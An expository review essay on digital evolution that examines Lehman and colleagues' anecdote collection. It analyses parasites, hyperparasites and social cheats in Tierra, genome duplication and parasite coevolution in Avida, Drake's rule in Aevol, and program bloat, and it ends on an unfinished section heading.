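# Parasitism and cheating in digital evolution, and their parallels in biology

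## What digital evolution is, and the eight cases of convergence with biology

Digital evolution is the evolution of programs or data inside a computer through copying, variation and selection. Engineers use it to search for designs, and biologists use it to study evolution more easily than they can in nature. Some of these systems evolve digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, inside a simulated computer. A digital organism's genome is its sequence of instructions. Since 1990, researchers have watched such programs evolve parasitism, defences against parasites, cooperation, and cheating that exploits cooperators, although nobody programmed these strategies.

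The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes evolution as requiring replication, variation and differences in fitness, but not DNA. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that a computer can supply all three with very little code. The program duplicates a data structure in memory, then changes a few randomly chosen elements of the copy. Selection takes more thought, because the experimenter must choose how to determine which copies reproduce.

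Most engineering uses of digital evolution rely on a fitness function, a score written by the experimenter that determines which candidates reproduce. Someone who wants a walking robot might score each simulated controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, then breed from the best, as a horse breeder would, but with the judging automated. Open-ended evolution has no score or target. Programs compete for processor time to run their copying code and for memory to hold the copies, and those that copy themselves successfully persist.

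### The collection

For years, researchers in this field shared their oddest results mainly by word of mouth. They saw a run that exploited a bug, or solved a problem other than the intended one, as a nuisance, and journal articles tend to report the final experiment that worked. So Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic sent an open call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, with the submitters as co-authors, first as a preprint in 2018 and then in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020.

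Lehman and colleagues sorted the 32 cases into four categories. "Misspecified fitness functions" covers cases where a score rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended. "Unintended debugging" covers solutions that exploit faults in software or hardware. "Exceeding experimenter expectations" covers legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenter expected evolution to produce. "Convergence with biology" covers results that resemble ones in nature. Convergence is the independent evolution of similar traits.

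Lehman and colleagues argue that convergence is surprising even though programmers copied the basic scheme from biology, because only the abstract principles carry over. Mutation rates, genome sizes, population sizes, the way a genome maps to a body or behaviour, and the complexity of the environment all differ greatly from nature's, so nothing guarantees similar outcomes. This argument is stronger for some systems than for others. The designers of Aevol, a model of bacterial genomes, gave it double-stranded sequences with promoters and with start and stop codons, so a resemblance to real bacterial genomes is less surprising there than in Tierra, whose organisms are machine code.

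| Case | System | Result | Biological counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscles and bones | VoxCAD, a simulator of soft bodies | Robots with opposed contracting regions, a few with stiff supports in long limbs | Muscle pairs such as biceps and triceps; bone |
| Parasitism | Tierra | Programs that ran a neighbour's copying code; also defences, cooperation and social cheats | Parasites, immunity, arms races |
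| Vestigial organs | ERO, a system of virtual creatures | A swimmer with a tiny leftover "fin" | Vestigial organs |
| Genome duplication | Avida | Programs about twice as long as their ancestor | Whole-genome duplication |
| Temporary setbacks | Avida | A complex function that evolved by way of harmful mutations | Complex traits that evolve across fitness valleys |
| Drake's rule | Aevol | Shorter genomes at higher mutation rates | The same inverse relation in microbes |
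| Program bloat | Genetic programming | Programs full of code with no effect | Selection for robustness to mutation |
| Costly genes shielded from selection | Aevol | Cooperation that persisted where its genes overlapped vital ones | Overlapping genes; checks on cheating in microbes |

Of the eight cases, parasitism and social cheating appeared in Tierra, and the loss of cooperation appeared in an Aevol experiment. Neither of the two Avida anecdotes involves a parasite or a cheat. The systems also differ in their kind of selection. Tierra is open-ended, Avida's organisms copy themselves but can run faster by performing set tasks, and the other five cases come from systems with a fitness function.

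### Muscles, bones and a leftover fin

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, built soft robots out of small cubes, usually up to ten along each side. Each cube was made of one of four materials. Two swelled and shrank by 20% in a steady rhythm, in opposite phase, and the other two were passive, one soft and one stiff. A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten cycles. Each of 35 runs bred a population of 30 for 1,000 generations. Some of the robots crawled like inchworms, with patches of the two active materials pulling against each other, and some galloped.

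Lehman and colleagues seem too generous when they write that evolution had to discover the benefit of opposing muscle groups from scratch, because the experimenters supplied two muscle materials that already worked in opposition, and only their arrangement evolved. The way the genome described a body also helped with the arrangement. A small network of mathematical functions took in each cube's coordinates and gave out its material, which makes large regular patches likely. When Cheney and colleagues instead gave every cube its own independent entry in the genome, the materials stayed scattered almost at random and the robots barely improved. A reader who knows the case only as an anecdote, illustrated with a galloping robot, would not guess that adding the stiff material, the counterpart of bone, made no significant difference to the distance travelled, or that the robots rarely used it.

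The vestigial fin evolved in one of Peter Krcah's virtual creatures. Mutations could add, shrink or move body parts, but his code never removed one entirely. One swimming creature had inherited a big random block from early in its ancestry. When the block began to interfere with movement, a series of mutations shrank it to the smallest allowed size and moved it to where it did the least harm, so that it ended up looking like an ornament. Its history resembles that of a vestigial organ, but the fin persisted because mutations couldn't remove it, so we can learn little from it about why real organs persist.

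### Drake's rule

Drake's rule is a regularity in microbes. Drake (2009), in *Avoiding Dangerous Missense*, compared mutation rates in viruses, bacteria and microbial eukaryotes whose genome sizes vary about 10,000-fold, and found that for most of them

mutation rate per base pair × genome length ≈ 0.003 to 0.004 mutations per genome.

A genome ten times as long therefore has about a tenth of the mutation rate at each position. Drake called the constancy unexplained.

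Carole Knibbe and Guillaume Beslon originally built Aevol to study the order of genes along a genome, but that project was going badly. Knibbe told the bioinformatician Laurent Duret that the only clear signal was a link between mutation rate and genome size, in both coding and noncoding DNA, which she considered trivial. Duret replied that the result for noncoding DNA was new. Theory already predicted a limit on coding DNA, since a genome with too many genes for its mutation rate cannot pass its information on intact, but nobody had predicted a limit on noncoding DNA.

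The explanation that grew out of this conversation turns on large rearrangements, the duplications and deletions that affect long stretches of a genome at once. Fischer, Bernard and colleagues (2014), in *A Model for Genome Size Evolution*, start from an asymmetry that is easy to miss. Suppose that a duplication adds, and a deletion removes, half the genome on average. A genome of 1,000 bases that loses half and then duplicates half goes to 500 and then 750. In the other order it goes to 1,500 and then, again, to 750. Because the changes multiply, the right scale is logarithmic, and on that scale a large deletion moves genome size by −1 on average and a duplication by 2 ln 2 − 1, or about +0.39. It takes roughly 2.6 duplications to undo one deletion. Genome size therefore stays bounded, with no selection at all, as long as

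(2 ln 2 − 1) × duplication rate < large-deletion rate.

Selection can also favor smaller genomes. In *Genome Streamlining*, Luiselli, Rouzaud-Cornabas and colleagues (2024) took five Aevol lines that had evolved for 10 million generations and raised the mutation rate fourfold or sixteenfold, with ten repeats for each line. The share of offspring with exactly their parent's fitness fell at once from 92% to 71% in the fourfold runs and to 26% in the sixteenfold runs. Over the next 2 million generations, the genomes lost both coding and noncoding DNA. Useless DNA is a liability because each extra stretch gives rearrangements another place to begin, and a big rearrangement can reach the genes.

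The match with Drake's rule is looser than the anecdote suggests. Under Drake's rule, the number of mutations per genome is nearly constant, but in the runs with a fourfold higher mutation rate it roughly tripled, because the average genome only shrank from about 14,000 base pairs to about 11,300. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Luiselli and colleagues fixed the mutation rate and let genome size respond, while Drake took the constancy as a sign that evolution tunes the mutation rate itself. Luiselli and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of coding DNA may instead select for a lower mutation rate, and call for experiments in which both genome size and mutation rate can evolve. Later theory has turned to how much of a genome is noncoding. In the mathematical model of *Structural Mutations Set an Equilibrium Noncoding Genome Fraction*, that share depends only on mutation biases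 and on population size multiplied by mutation rate.

### Bloat

Genetic programming evolves computer programs against a fitness function, usually by mutating them and swapping parts between two parents (crossover). Early users found that their programs kept growing until evolution became very slow, and that removing most of the extra code didn't change what the programs did.

Lehman and colleagues consider this mystery solved. Most mutations and swaps do damage. If ten of a program's twenty instructions are working ones, a random change to one instruction hits a working one half the time. If the program has a hundred instructions and the same ten work, that falls to a tenth of the time. The padded program performs no better, but more of its offspring are unharmed, so padding spreads. Altenberg made a similar argument in 1994, and the summary on *Lee Altenberg's Home Page* describes programs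 changing from "innovative code to conservative code" as populations mature.

Not everyone considers the protection explanation settled. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) calls it "one prominent theory". The literature review in *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) also describes a rival account, in which selection for fitness alone is enough to make programs grow. Crossover produces many short programs, and if programs below some minimum size rarely perform well, selection keeps discarding them and the average size gradually rises.

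The best direct test among these works supports the idea that unused code protects programs from mutation, but the effect depends on how mutation is applied. In *The Struggle for Existence* (2023), programs competed for limited computing capacity, and longer programs did better than shorter ones that executed identical code. Mutation struck at most once per program in those runs, so extra length diluted the risk to the working code. When each instruction could mutate independently, length no longer diluted that risk and the advantage vanished. The same dependence explains why padding helps in genetic programming but hurts in Aevol, two of the eight cases that seem to conflict. Aevol applies its mutation rates per base pair and includes large rearrangements, so extra DNA leads to more damage.

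### Two meanings of "cheating"

Lehman and colleagues use the word "cheat" for two different things. One is a social cheat, which exploits other organisms by benefiting from their cooperation without contributing. In Tierra, social cheats took processor time from programs that were cooperating with one another. Social cheating doesn't require a fitness function, and Tierra didn't have one.

Some of Krcah's jumping creatures cheated in the other sense, by gaming the score, which means meeting the experimenter's test or fitness function without doing what the experimenter wanted. Krcah scored the creatures by how far the block that started out lowest rose above the ground, and some evolved into a tall pole with a heavy head that toppled over and swung its foot into the air without jumping. Similarly, an evolved repair for a faulty sorting program made the program return an empty list, which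 the test accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The Avida organisms that "played dead" in a test environment also gamed the score, and Lehman and colleagues classify them under misspecified fitness functions.

One can tell the two apart by imagining the organism alone. The toppling pole would still get its high score with no other organisms present, but a social cheat would have none to exploit. Organisms scored by a fitness function can still evolve to exploit others. In experiments by Sara Mitri and colleagues, robots earned their score by finding food and avoiding poison. After some had come to treat blue light as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to shine blue light at the poison. Lehman and colleagues compare this to aggressive mimicry in nature but list it under exceeded expectations instead of convergence with biology, so the eight cases don't include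 every biological parallel in their paper.

### What selected anecdotes can show

The collection is strong evidence that parasites or bloat can arise unplanned. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, and these anecdotes are first-hand accounts from the people who ran the experiments, many of them backed by published studies.

The 32 stories are almost worthless as evidence of how often such results occur. Contributors sent in results that had struck them, and the organisers then picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing remarkable evolved, and a result that looked like nothing in biology could not have entered the convergence category. Lehman and colleagues nonetheless conclude that surprise in digital evolution is common rather than exceptional. They may be right, but a selected set of stories cannot settle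 the question, and they themselves propose surveying researchers to measure how often surprises occur.

They also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Almost every anecdote has a tidy explanation by the time it reaches print, and they ask readers to give the original experimenters some leeway for not having seen it coming. That is reasonable, but how surprising a strategy was doesn't establish whether anyone wrote it into the code. Krcah's fin seems obvious once one knows that mutation could never delete a part, but nobody designed it. The soft robots' opposing muscles impressed the people who bred them, even though they had built the opposition into the materials.

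## Tierra: parasites, defences, cooperation and cheats

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wrote Tierra hoping to set off inside a computer something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. He started with a single hand-written program that could only copy itself (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). Its descendants included parasites, which reproduce by using the code or computer time of another organism, called the host.

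### The machine

Tierra is a simulated computer with a memory of about 60,000 instructions. Each organism occupies a block of this memory and has its own simulated processor. The processor tracks the next instruction to execute and stores a few numbers, such as addresses and lengths, in registers. The processors take turns in a queue. Ray could give all organisms turns of equal length, which favours short genomes because they take less time to copy, or turns proportional to their size, which removes that advantage.

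When memory is about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" begins killing organisms. Newborns join the bottom of its queue and the organism at the top dies, so the risk of death mostly rises with age. An organism whose instructions fail moves up the queue and tends to die sooner.

Ray had programs in Tierra jump to templates instead of the numbered addresses used in ordinary machine code, where a random change to the number almost always breaks the program. A template is a short pattern of marker instructions, which do nothing when executed and come in two kinds, 0 and 1. A jump followed by 0011 sends the processor to the nearest 1100, the complementary pattern. The search usually covers 200 to 400 instructions and can continue past the organism's own boundary.

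Each organism has exclusive write access to its own block of memory and to the second block it requests for its offspring. But any organism can read its neighbours' code and execute it with its own processor. All the exploitation described below depends on this.

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* lists all 80 instructions of the ancestor, 48 of which are markers. The ancestor finds the template 1111 at its beginning and 1110 at its end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It requests a block of memory of that length, then calls its copying routine, which begins with the template 1100 and copies one instruction at a time. Finally it divides, and the offspring receives its own processor. The ancestor executes 839 instructions to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one.

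Mutations come mainly from copying errors, which flip one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. A slower background process flips a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 steps.

### The first parasite

The template at the start of the copying routine, 1100, differs by one bit from the template that marks the organism's end, 1110. The bit is in instruction 42, counting from zero. If that bit flips, the organism has two end markers. It searches forward for its end, so it reaches the false marker first and measures itself as 45 instructions long. Its offspring therefore receives only instructions 0 to 44, which don't include the copying routine.

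The 45-instruction organism can't reproduce alone, but it can next to an ancestor. It measures itself, requests memory and calls for the template 1100, and the search finds the neighbour's copying routine. The parasite's processor then executes that routine, which copies whatever the processor's registers point to. Because the registers hold the parasite's address and length, the routine produces another parasite. A return instruction at the end sends the processor back to the parasite's own code. The parasite's mutant parent already depended on a neighbour in the same way, because its own copying routine had lost the template it was calling for.

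This is a mild sort of parasitism. The parasite uses its own processor time, and Ray also calls it "commensal", a biologist's word for an organism that lives off another without harming it. The host suffers only from competition for space, but that competition is strong when every organism gets a turn of the same length, because the parasite has far less to copy.

Ray reports that parasites typically begin to appear within the first few million steps. He doesn't calculate how long the mutation in instruction 42 should take, but his figures allow a rough estimate. Each instruction is five bits, so the ancestor's genome has 400. With one error per 1,000 instructions copied, a birth involves 0.08 errors on average, and the chance that this particular bit flips is 0.08/400, or 1 in 5,000. With one error per 2,500 instructions, it is 1 in 12,500. The average wait is therefore

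5,000 births × 813 steps ≈ 4 million steps, or

12,500 births × 813 steps ≈ 10 million steps.

That is a little slower than Ray's "first few million", but it includes only copying errors in one bit. Once memory holds about 375 organisms, background mutation should flip the same bit in one of them roughly every 8 million steps. Other mutations can also produce parasites. The early arrival of parasites therefore doesn't require unusual luck.

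### Hosts and parasites together

To study how hosts and parasites affected each other's numbers, Ray turned mutation off. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, as in the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach. Their calls failed, the failures moved them up the reaper's queue, and they died. The hosts then recovered.

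Ray also tested whether parasites affect diversity. He ran hosts of 20 different lengths together for 30 million steps, after which only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite added, 15 host lengths survived along with the parasite. Ray compares the parasite to a keystone species, whose presence keeps other species from being crowded out. He describes only one run of each kind, both under conditions that favoured short genomes, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

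### From resistance to social cheats

Some 79-instruction organisms resisted the parasite. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced for a while and then died out, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. In freely evolving populations, 79-instruction organisms dominated for long periods while new parasites kept appearing but failed to spread.

Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame the hosts' resistance. Ray tested one that descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of instruction 39. It could coexist with the resistant hosts, but the 14 earlier genotypes of the same length that he tested could not invade. These trials are good evidence that hosts were resistant and that a parasite could overcome the resistance, but Ray doesn't explain how either worked.

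He does explain how the hyperparasites exploit parasites. One of them was 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 places. When a parasite's processor entered the hyperparasite's copying routine, the routine sent it to the hyperparasite's own reproduction loop instead of back to the parasite. That loop measured the hyperparasite again after every copy, which overwrote the parasite's address and length in the registers. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyperparasite.

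Hyperparasites drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Organisms of 61 instructions then took over, and these could reproduce only in groups. To measure itself again, such an organism jumped to a template at the end of its genome instead of the beginning. If a similar organism lay just before it in memory, the search found the template at the end of that neighbour, and the processor ran on from there into the beginning of the organism that had jumped. An organism without a suitable neighbour failed to reproduce.

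Ray calls this cooperation and suggests that high relatedness made it possible. He also attributes its success to the smaller genomes it allowed. The social organisms had cut their templates from four markers to three, leaving only eight possible patterns, and sharing templates with neighbours helped them manage with so few. This looks more like mutual dependence than altruism, since the neighbour seems to give up very little. The processor doing the work belongs to the organism that jumped.

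Social cheats could still exploit this arrangement. A cheat of only 27 instructions sat between two social organisms and caught the processor as it passed from one to the other. The cheat loaded its own address and length into the registers, then sent the processor into the next organism's code just after the self-measurement step. That code then copied the cheat.

According to Ray, this arms race took place over about a billion steps. He doesn't say how often other runs went through the same stages.

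A different exploit appeared at the end of a run of 15 billion steps, in which an organism's share of processor time depended on how much memory it occupied. One organism with a genome of 36 instructions measured its length and doubled the result before requesting memory for its offspring. The offspring got space for 72 instructions and twice the processor time. To stop copying at the right place, the program counted down by two for every instruction it copied. This resembles gaming a score, although there was no score here, because the organism inflated the measure of size that Ray's system used to allocate processor time.

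### Are parasites inevitable?

Nearly all cellular life carries genetic parasites, such as viruses and stretches of DNA that spread copies of themselves through a genome. Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017), in *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, argue that such parasites are inevitable because replicators without them are evolutionarily unstable.

In one thought experiment, a replicator's genome encodes the machinery that copies genomes and also carries a signal by which the machinery recognises what to copy. If the copying code and the signal lie at least partly in different places, a deletion can damage the code but leave the signal intact. Other replicators' machinery will still copy the shortened genome, and faster, because there is less to copy. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues saw viral RNA shrink in much this way in test tubes. Tierra's first parasite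 fits the pattern well, since it lost the copying code but kept the instructions needed to call another program's.

A replicator could protect itself from parasites if its recognition signal included all of the code for the copying machinery, because any deletion from that code would then spoil the signal too. But checking all of that code uses resources and brings no benefit while there are no parasites. Replicators that check less will then outcompete it, and parasites can exploit these replicators.

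Koonin and colleagues put the trade-off into a small model. Let *q* be the parasite's advantage in copying speed, *e* the strength of the host's defence and *α* the cost of that defence, and let *d*ᴿ and *d*ᴾ be the death rates of hosts and parasites. The defence keeps a rare parasite out only if

(1 + *e*) / (1 + *αe*) > *q* × *d*ᴿ / *d*ᴾ.

With no defence, the left side is 1. If the death rates are equal, any parasite that copies faster than its host can invade. Going by genome length alone, the first parasite in Tierra would have a *q* of about 80/45, or 1.8.

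In his published review, Eric van Nimwegen accepted Koonin and colleagues' evolutionary argument but said that it didn't cover every conceivable replicator and that their appeals to thermodynamics were wrong. He also suggested that perfectly defended organisms might persist alongside poorly defended ones, whose parasites would keep defence useful. Koonin and colleagues replied that they weren't claiming a mathematical proof, and changed "thermodynamic instability" in the title to "evolutionary instability". They kept the thermodynamics in the text, although the argument seems to work just as well without it.

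Whether parasites then persist is another matter. Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, analysed the same model, in which a parasite has lost the ability to make the copying machinery but can still recruit it. Write *R* for the number of hosts and *F* for the fraction of resources still free. The host population holds steady when

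*R* × *F* = (1 + *αe*) × *d*ᴿ,

and the parasite population when

*R* × *F* = (1 + *e*) × *d*ᴾ / *q*.

The left sides are identical but the right sides are almost never equal, so the host and parasite can't coexist. A weak parasite dies out, while a strong one destroys its hosts and then dies out too. Berezovskaya and colleagues find stable coexistence only after changing the model so that the parasite gets its resources from the host and no longer depends on *F*.

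Tierra's parasites coexisted with their hosts even though both competed for the same memory, probably because two of the model's assumptions don't hold in Tierra. The model is well mixed, so every parasite can meet every host, whereas a parasite in Tierra can search only a small part of memory. The model also requires a host to meet another host before it can reproduce, so a sparse population collapses. Tierra's ancestor carries its own copying routine and can reproduce alone, so hosts can recover from small numbers.

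The inevitability argument assumes that one replicator's machinery will copy another's genome. If each replicator's machinery copied only its own genome, a mutant that lost the machinery would be sterile. Sharing is hard to avoid in biochemistry, since an enzyme will act on any molecule that fits it, but in a computer the programmer decides whether to allow it.

### How much did Ray build in?

Ray argues that the interactions were not programmed. The ancestor could only copy itself, and at first organisms could do better only by copying themselves more efficiently. Once one organism could exploit another, selection also favoured better exploitation and better defences, so the organisms themselves changed what it took to succeed. He adds that these results came from the first ancestor and the first instruction set he designed, which is a good reason to doubt that he adjusted the system until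 parasites appeared.

Ray did know, however, that his design would determine which relationships were possible, and he gave parasite and host as an example. He let every organism read and execute the code of others, and he let template searches cross from one organism into the next. He also wrote the copying code as a separate routine with its own template, which differed from the end marker by only one bit, apparently by accident.

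Tim Taylor, who built a related system called Cosmos, writes in his doctoral thesis, *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life* (1999), that Tierra's parasites are less surprising once one considers how template addressing works. Programs in Cosmos generally couldn't read each other's memory, and no parasites evolved there, as he had expected. Avida's default settings also keep programs from reading their neighbours' code. In a later book chapter, *Creativity in Evolution*, Taylor says that parasites and the related phenomena emerged in Tierra "only because it was very easy for evolution to discover them".

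Taylor is right about the first parasite, which was one mutation away from the ancestor. His criticism applies less to the hyperparasites and the cheats. Ray's design allowed one organism to take over another's processor, but the ancestor did not do this, and the hyperparasite that Ray analysed had 19 changed instructions. Parasitism is also not unique to Tierra's design. Taylor describes experiments that Nils Barricelli began in 1953, in which patterns of numbers reproduced along a line of cells according to simple rules. Parasites appeared there too, and infected patterns that had evolved good strategies for playing a game.

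Ray created one of the relationships he reports by hand. He split the ancestor into two organisms, one of 46 instructions and one of 64, each missing part of the copying code. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. Ray says he doesn't know whether such mutualism ever arose by itself, so this partnership doesn't belong on the list of evolved strategies.

Ray also warns that the biological names depend partly on the observer. Trained as an ecologist, he saw ecology in Tierra, and he expected biologists with other training to notice other things. "It seems that what we see is what we know," he writes. The warning applies most to words like "social", since the 61-instruction organisms did little that the word suggests beyond needing each other's templates. It matters less for the parasites and cheats, because anyone can trace whose processor is copying whose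 genome in the code.

Tierra was much less successful at its original goal of growing diversity and complexity. Taylor thinks its programs could interact in so few ways that most innovations were just faster copying or new ways of using a neighbour's code. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2003), Russell Standish measured the complexity of organisms during a run in which selection was neutral with respect to size. The organisms got longer, but their complexity didn't increase.

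Ray and his colleagues later tried to evolve programs whose parallel processes did different jobs, as the cells of an animal do. By 1998, Taylor reports, they had managed only to keep a hand-written example from degenerating, and to do so they had to add new kinds of mutation and recombination to the system. The program had ten processes, two for reproduction and eight for sensing its surroundings.

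## Avida: unplanned adaptations and parasites built in by researchers

Avida keeps much of Tierra's design, including the jumps to templates. The main difference is that Tierra's organisms can execute their neighbours' code, while an Avida organism has private memory by default, so its jumps can only lead to other parts of its own genome. A mutant that lost its copying routine would have no other to call and would fail to reproduce. Parasitism of Tierra's kind therefore can't arise, and researchers who wanted parasites in Avida had to build them in.

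### How organisms earn processor time

According to *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, Avida is the most widely used software for research in digital evolution. In one of its best-documented experiments, described in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied how complex traits originate. They started each population with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor, enough to fill the grid. Each newborn took over its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, killing the occupant. Of the ancestor's 50 instructions, 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each birth introduced about 0.225 mutations on average.

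Organisms received processor time in proportion to their genome length, multiplied by a bonus for computing logic functions. An organism could take in numbers written as strings of 32 zeros and ones, work on them and put out a result. If the result matched one of nine functions at all 32 positions, the organism's program ran faster. The simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU ("equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU gives a 1 wherever two inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. Each function paid only once in an organism's life, but the bonuses multiplied. An organism that performed all nine therefore earned

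2² × 4² × 8² × 16² × 32 = 2²⁵, or about 34 million,

times the processor time of an organism of the same length that performed none.

The ancestor performed no logic functions. Only one of the 26 available instructions, *nand*, does any logic. It gives 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five *nand* operations, and the program Lenski and colleagues wrote for it had 19 instructions, which was apparently the shortest possible length.

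These bonuses make Avida less open-ended than Tierra. Nobody ranks the organisms and breeds from the best, but the researchers decide which computations pay.

### Genome duplication

Dusan Misevic, one of the organisers of the anecdote collection, came across doubled genomes while studying sexual reproduction. In *Digital Sex*, Misevic (2006) compared 100 populations that reproduced sexually, by recombining parents' genomes, with 100 asexual populations. Reviewers of an article on this work noticed that some of the data fell into two clusters. According to Lehman and colleagues, the clusters differed mainly in genome length. Genomes in one cluster had stayed near the ancestor's 50 instructions, and those in the other were about twice as long.

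The cause was in the copying loop. The ancestor's loop copies one instruction, tests whether it was the last one in the genome, and then either exits or repeats. If a mutation adds a second copy instruction to the loop, the organism copies two instructions per pass but still tests only once. This still works for a genome of 50 instructions, because the test comes after every second copy, including the 50th.

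If an insertion makes the genome 51 instructions long, the test after copy 50 comes one instruction before the end. By the next test, after copy 52, the organism has passed the end of its circular genome and copied its first instruction again, so it continues through the whole genome a second time. Copy 102 is again the last instruction, and this time a test follows it, so the organism stops with an offspring of 102 instructions.

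In general, the loop stops when the number of copies reaches the first multiple of the genome's length *L* that is even, which means *L* copies if *L* is even and 2*L* if it is odd. The doubled offspring has an even length, so it copies itself faithfully until an insertion or deletion makes the length odd again. This would help to explain why the lengths formed two clusters instead of growing without limit. Where processor time rises with genome length, as it did for Lenski and colleagues, the longer copying time is also not a handicap.

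Misevic found that genomes averaged at least 100 instructions in 35 of the sexual populations but only 9 of the asexual ones. He suggests that sex may have made doublings more frequent or produced better combinations in large genomes. To check whether doubling had distorted his comparison, he ran another 200 populations in which no organism could divide if its offspring was more than 10% longer or shorter than itself. Very large genomes didn't evolve, and the sexual populations lost their advantage in average fitness, which suggests that the doubled genomes had been useful.

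Researchers knew that duplications were possible in Avida, but nobody had intended them to arise this way. Only the outcome resembles biology, because living cells have no exit test to miss.

### Setbacks on the way to EQU

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when Lenski and colleagues also rewarded simpler functions. When they rewarded only EQU, it evolved in none of 50, even though those populations produced nearly twice as many genotypes. EQU had evolved by reusing instructions that performed simpler functions. In one population that they traced mutation by mutation, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. No particular simpler function was essential, however. EQU still evolved at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes they tried that left out one or two of them.

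They anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by rewarding the stepping stones, and reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a fair defense of the theory, but their reward table gave larger rewards for functions that needed more nand operations, so it marked out part of the way to EQU.

The population they traced took 111 steps from the ancestor to EQU, nearly all of them single mutations. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by only a few per cent, but two cut it by more than half. One of these two disrupted copying, and the next mutation in the line repaired the damage.

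The other came at step 110 and destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions. Only two organisms ever had that genotype, but the very next mutation in the line produced EQU. The harmful mutation might have preceded the beneficial one only by chance. To find out, Lenski and colleagues reversed it in the first organism that performed EQU. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the mutation that destroyed NAND had been necessary for EQU in that genome.

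Lehman and colleagues' retelling suggests that both of the large losses contributed to the evolution of EQU. In the original study, both occurred in this one lineage, but only the loss of NAND proved necessary. Other lineages showed the same pattern. In 5 of the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in 3 of those 5, EQU depended on it. This requires no foresight, because an organism with half its parent's fitness can still leave an offspring or two before its line dies out, and occasionally one of them has the mutation that makes the loss worthwhile.

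### Parasites by design

In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues used Avida to test whether parasites make their hosts more complex. They added parasites as a second kind of organism and wrote the rules of infection themselves. A host had to perform at least one of the nine logic functions to get the resource it needed to reproduce. A parasite could infect a host if they shared at least one function, even if their code performed it differently. The parasite then took 80% of the host's processor time and used it to copy itself. These parasites harmed their hosts more directly than the first parasite in Tierra, which ran its host's code on its own processor.

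Hosts and parasites could at first perform only NOT, which is as simple as NAND. Unlike in the earlier experiment, harder functions earned nothing extra. EQU still evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites, and in none of the 50 without. This result is much stronger evidence than Ray's single pair of runs on parasites and diversity. When Zaman and colleagues removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up less complex than those that kept their parasites, but more complex than those that never had any.

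Hosts had an obvious reason to abandon NOT once parasites targeted it, but it is less clear why they went on to evolve EQU. A complex function gives no protection in itself, since any parasite that shares it can infect the host. The first new function to evolve was usually NAND, which is no more complex than NOT. Hosts and parasites could have cycled through the same functions, with hosts returning to NOT whenever parasites had followed them to another.

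Zaman and colleagues attribute this to a "memory" of earlier hosts in the parasite population. Parasites often evolved to perform four or five functions, including some that had become rare among hosts, so a host that went back to an old function was likely to meet parasites that could still infect it. Functions that hosts had not used before were safer, and as the simple ones ran out, those left were increasingly the hard ones. Most hosts performed only one function at a time, because each additional function gave parasites another way to infect them.

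To test this explanation, Zaman and colleagues ran the contest between single organisms instead of populations. They picked one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect the new host, and so on for 50 rounds. Without a variety of hosts, a parasite gained little by keeping its old functions. The hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites, as the explanation predicts.

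In two other controls, the parasites varied but could not evolve in response to the hosts. In the "frozen" runs, each newborn parasite received a random genotype from the set that had existed halfway through an earlier run. In the "replayed" runs, the set changed every 1,000 time units, following the history of an earlier run. Hosts in both treatments became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved in response to them. Zaman and colleagues conclude that this mutual response played a major role in making hosts more complex. The frozen runs are the better evidence for that, because hosts wiped out their parasites in only 3 of 49 frozen runs, compared with 30 of the replayed runs and 12 of the ordinary ones, and a host population without parasites is under little selection to become more complex.

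The higher complexity with parasites did not depend on starting with simple hosts. When Zaman and colleagues started populations with EQU instead, complexity fell at first, then levelled off at a higher value with parasites than without.

The hosts' genomes also changed. Mutations that switched a host from one function to another were more than ten times as common in populations that had evolved with parasites as in populations that had evolved without them. Lineages that could change function in a single step were more likely to escape infection, although the researchers did not reward this flexibility directly.

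Zaman and colleagues supplied the parasites, the infection rule and the 80% share, so their experiment can't show how parasitism begins, as Tierra can. It does show how existing parasites can affect their hosts. The parasites' wide range of functions, the hosts' complexity and the hosts' readiness to switch functions all evolved during the experiment.

### Organisms that played dead

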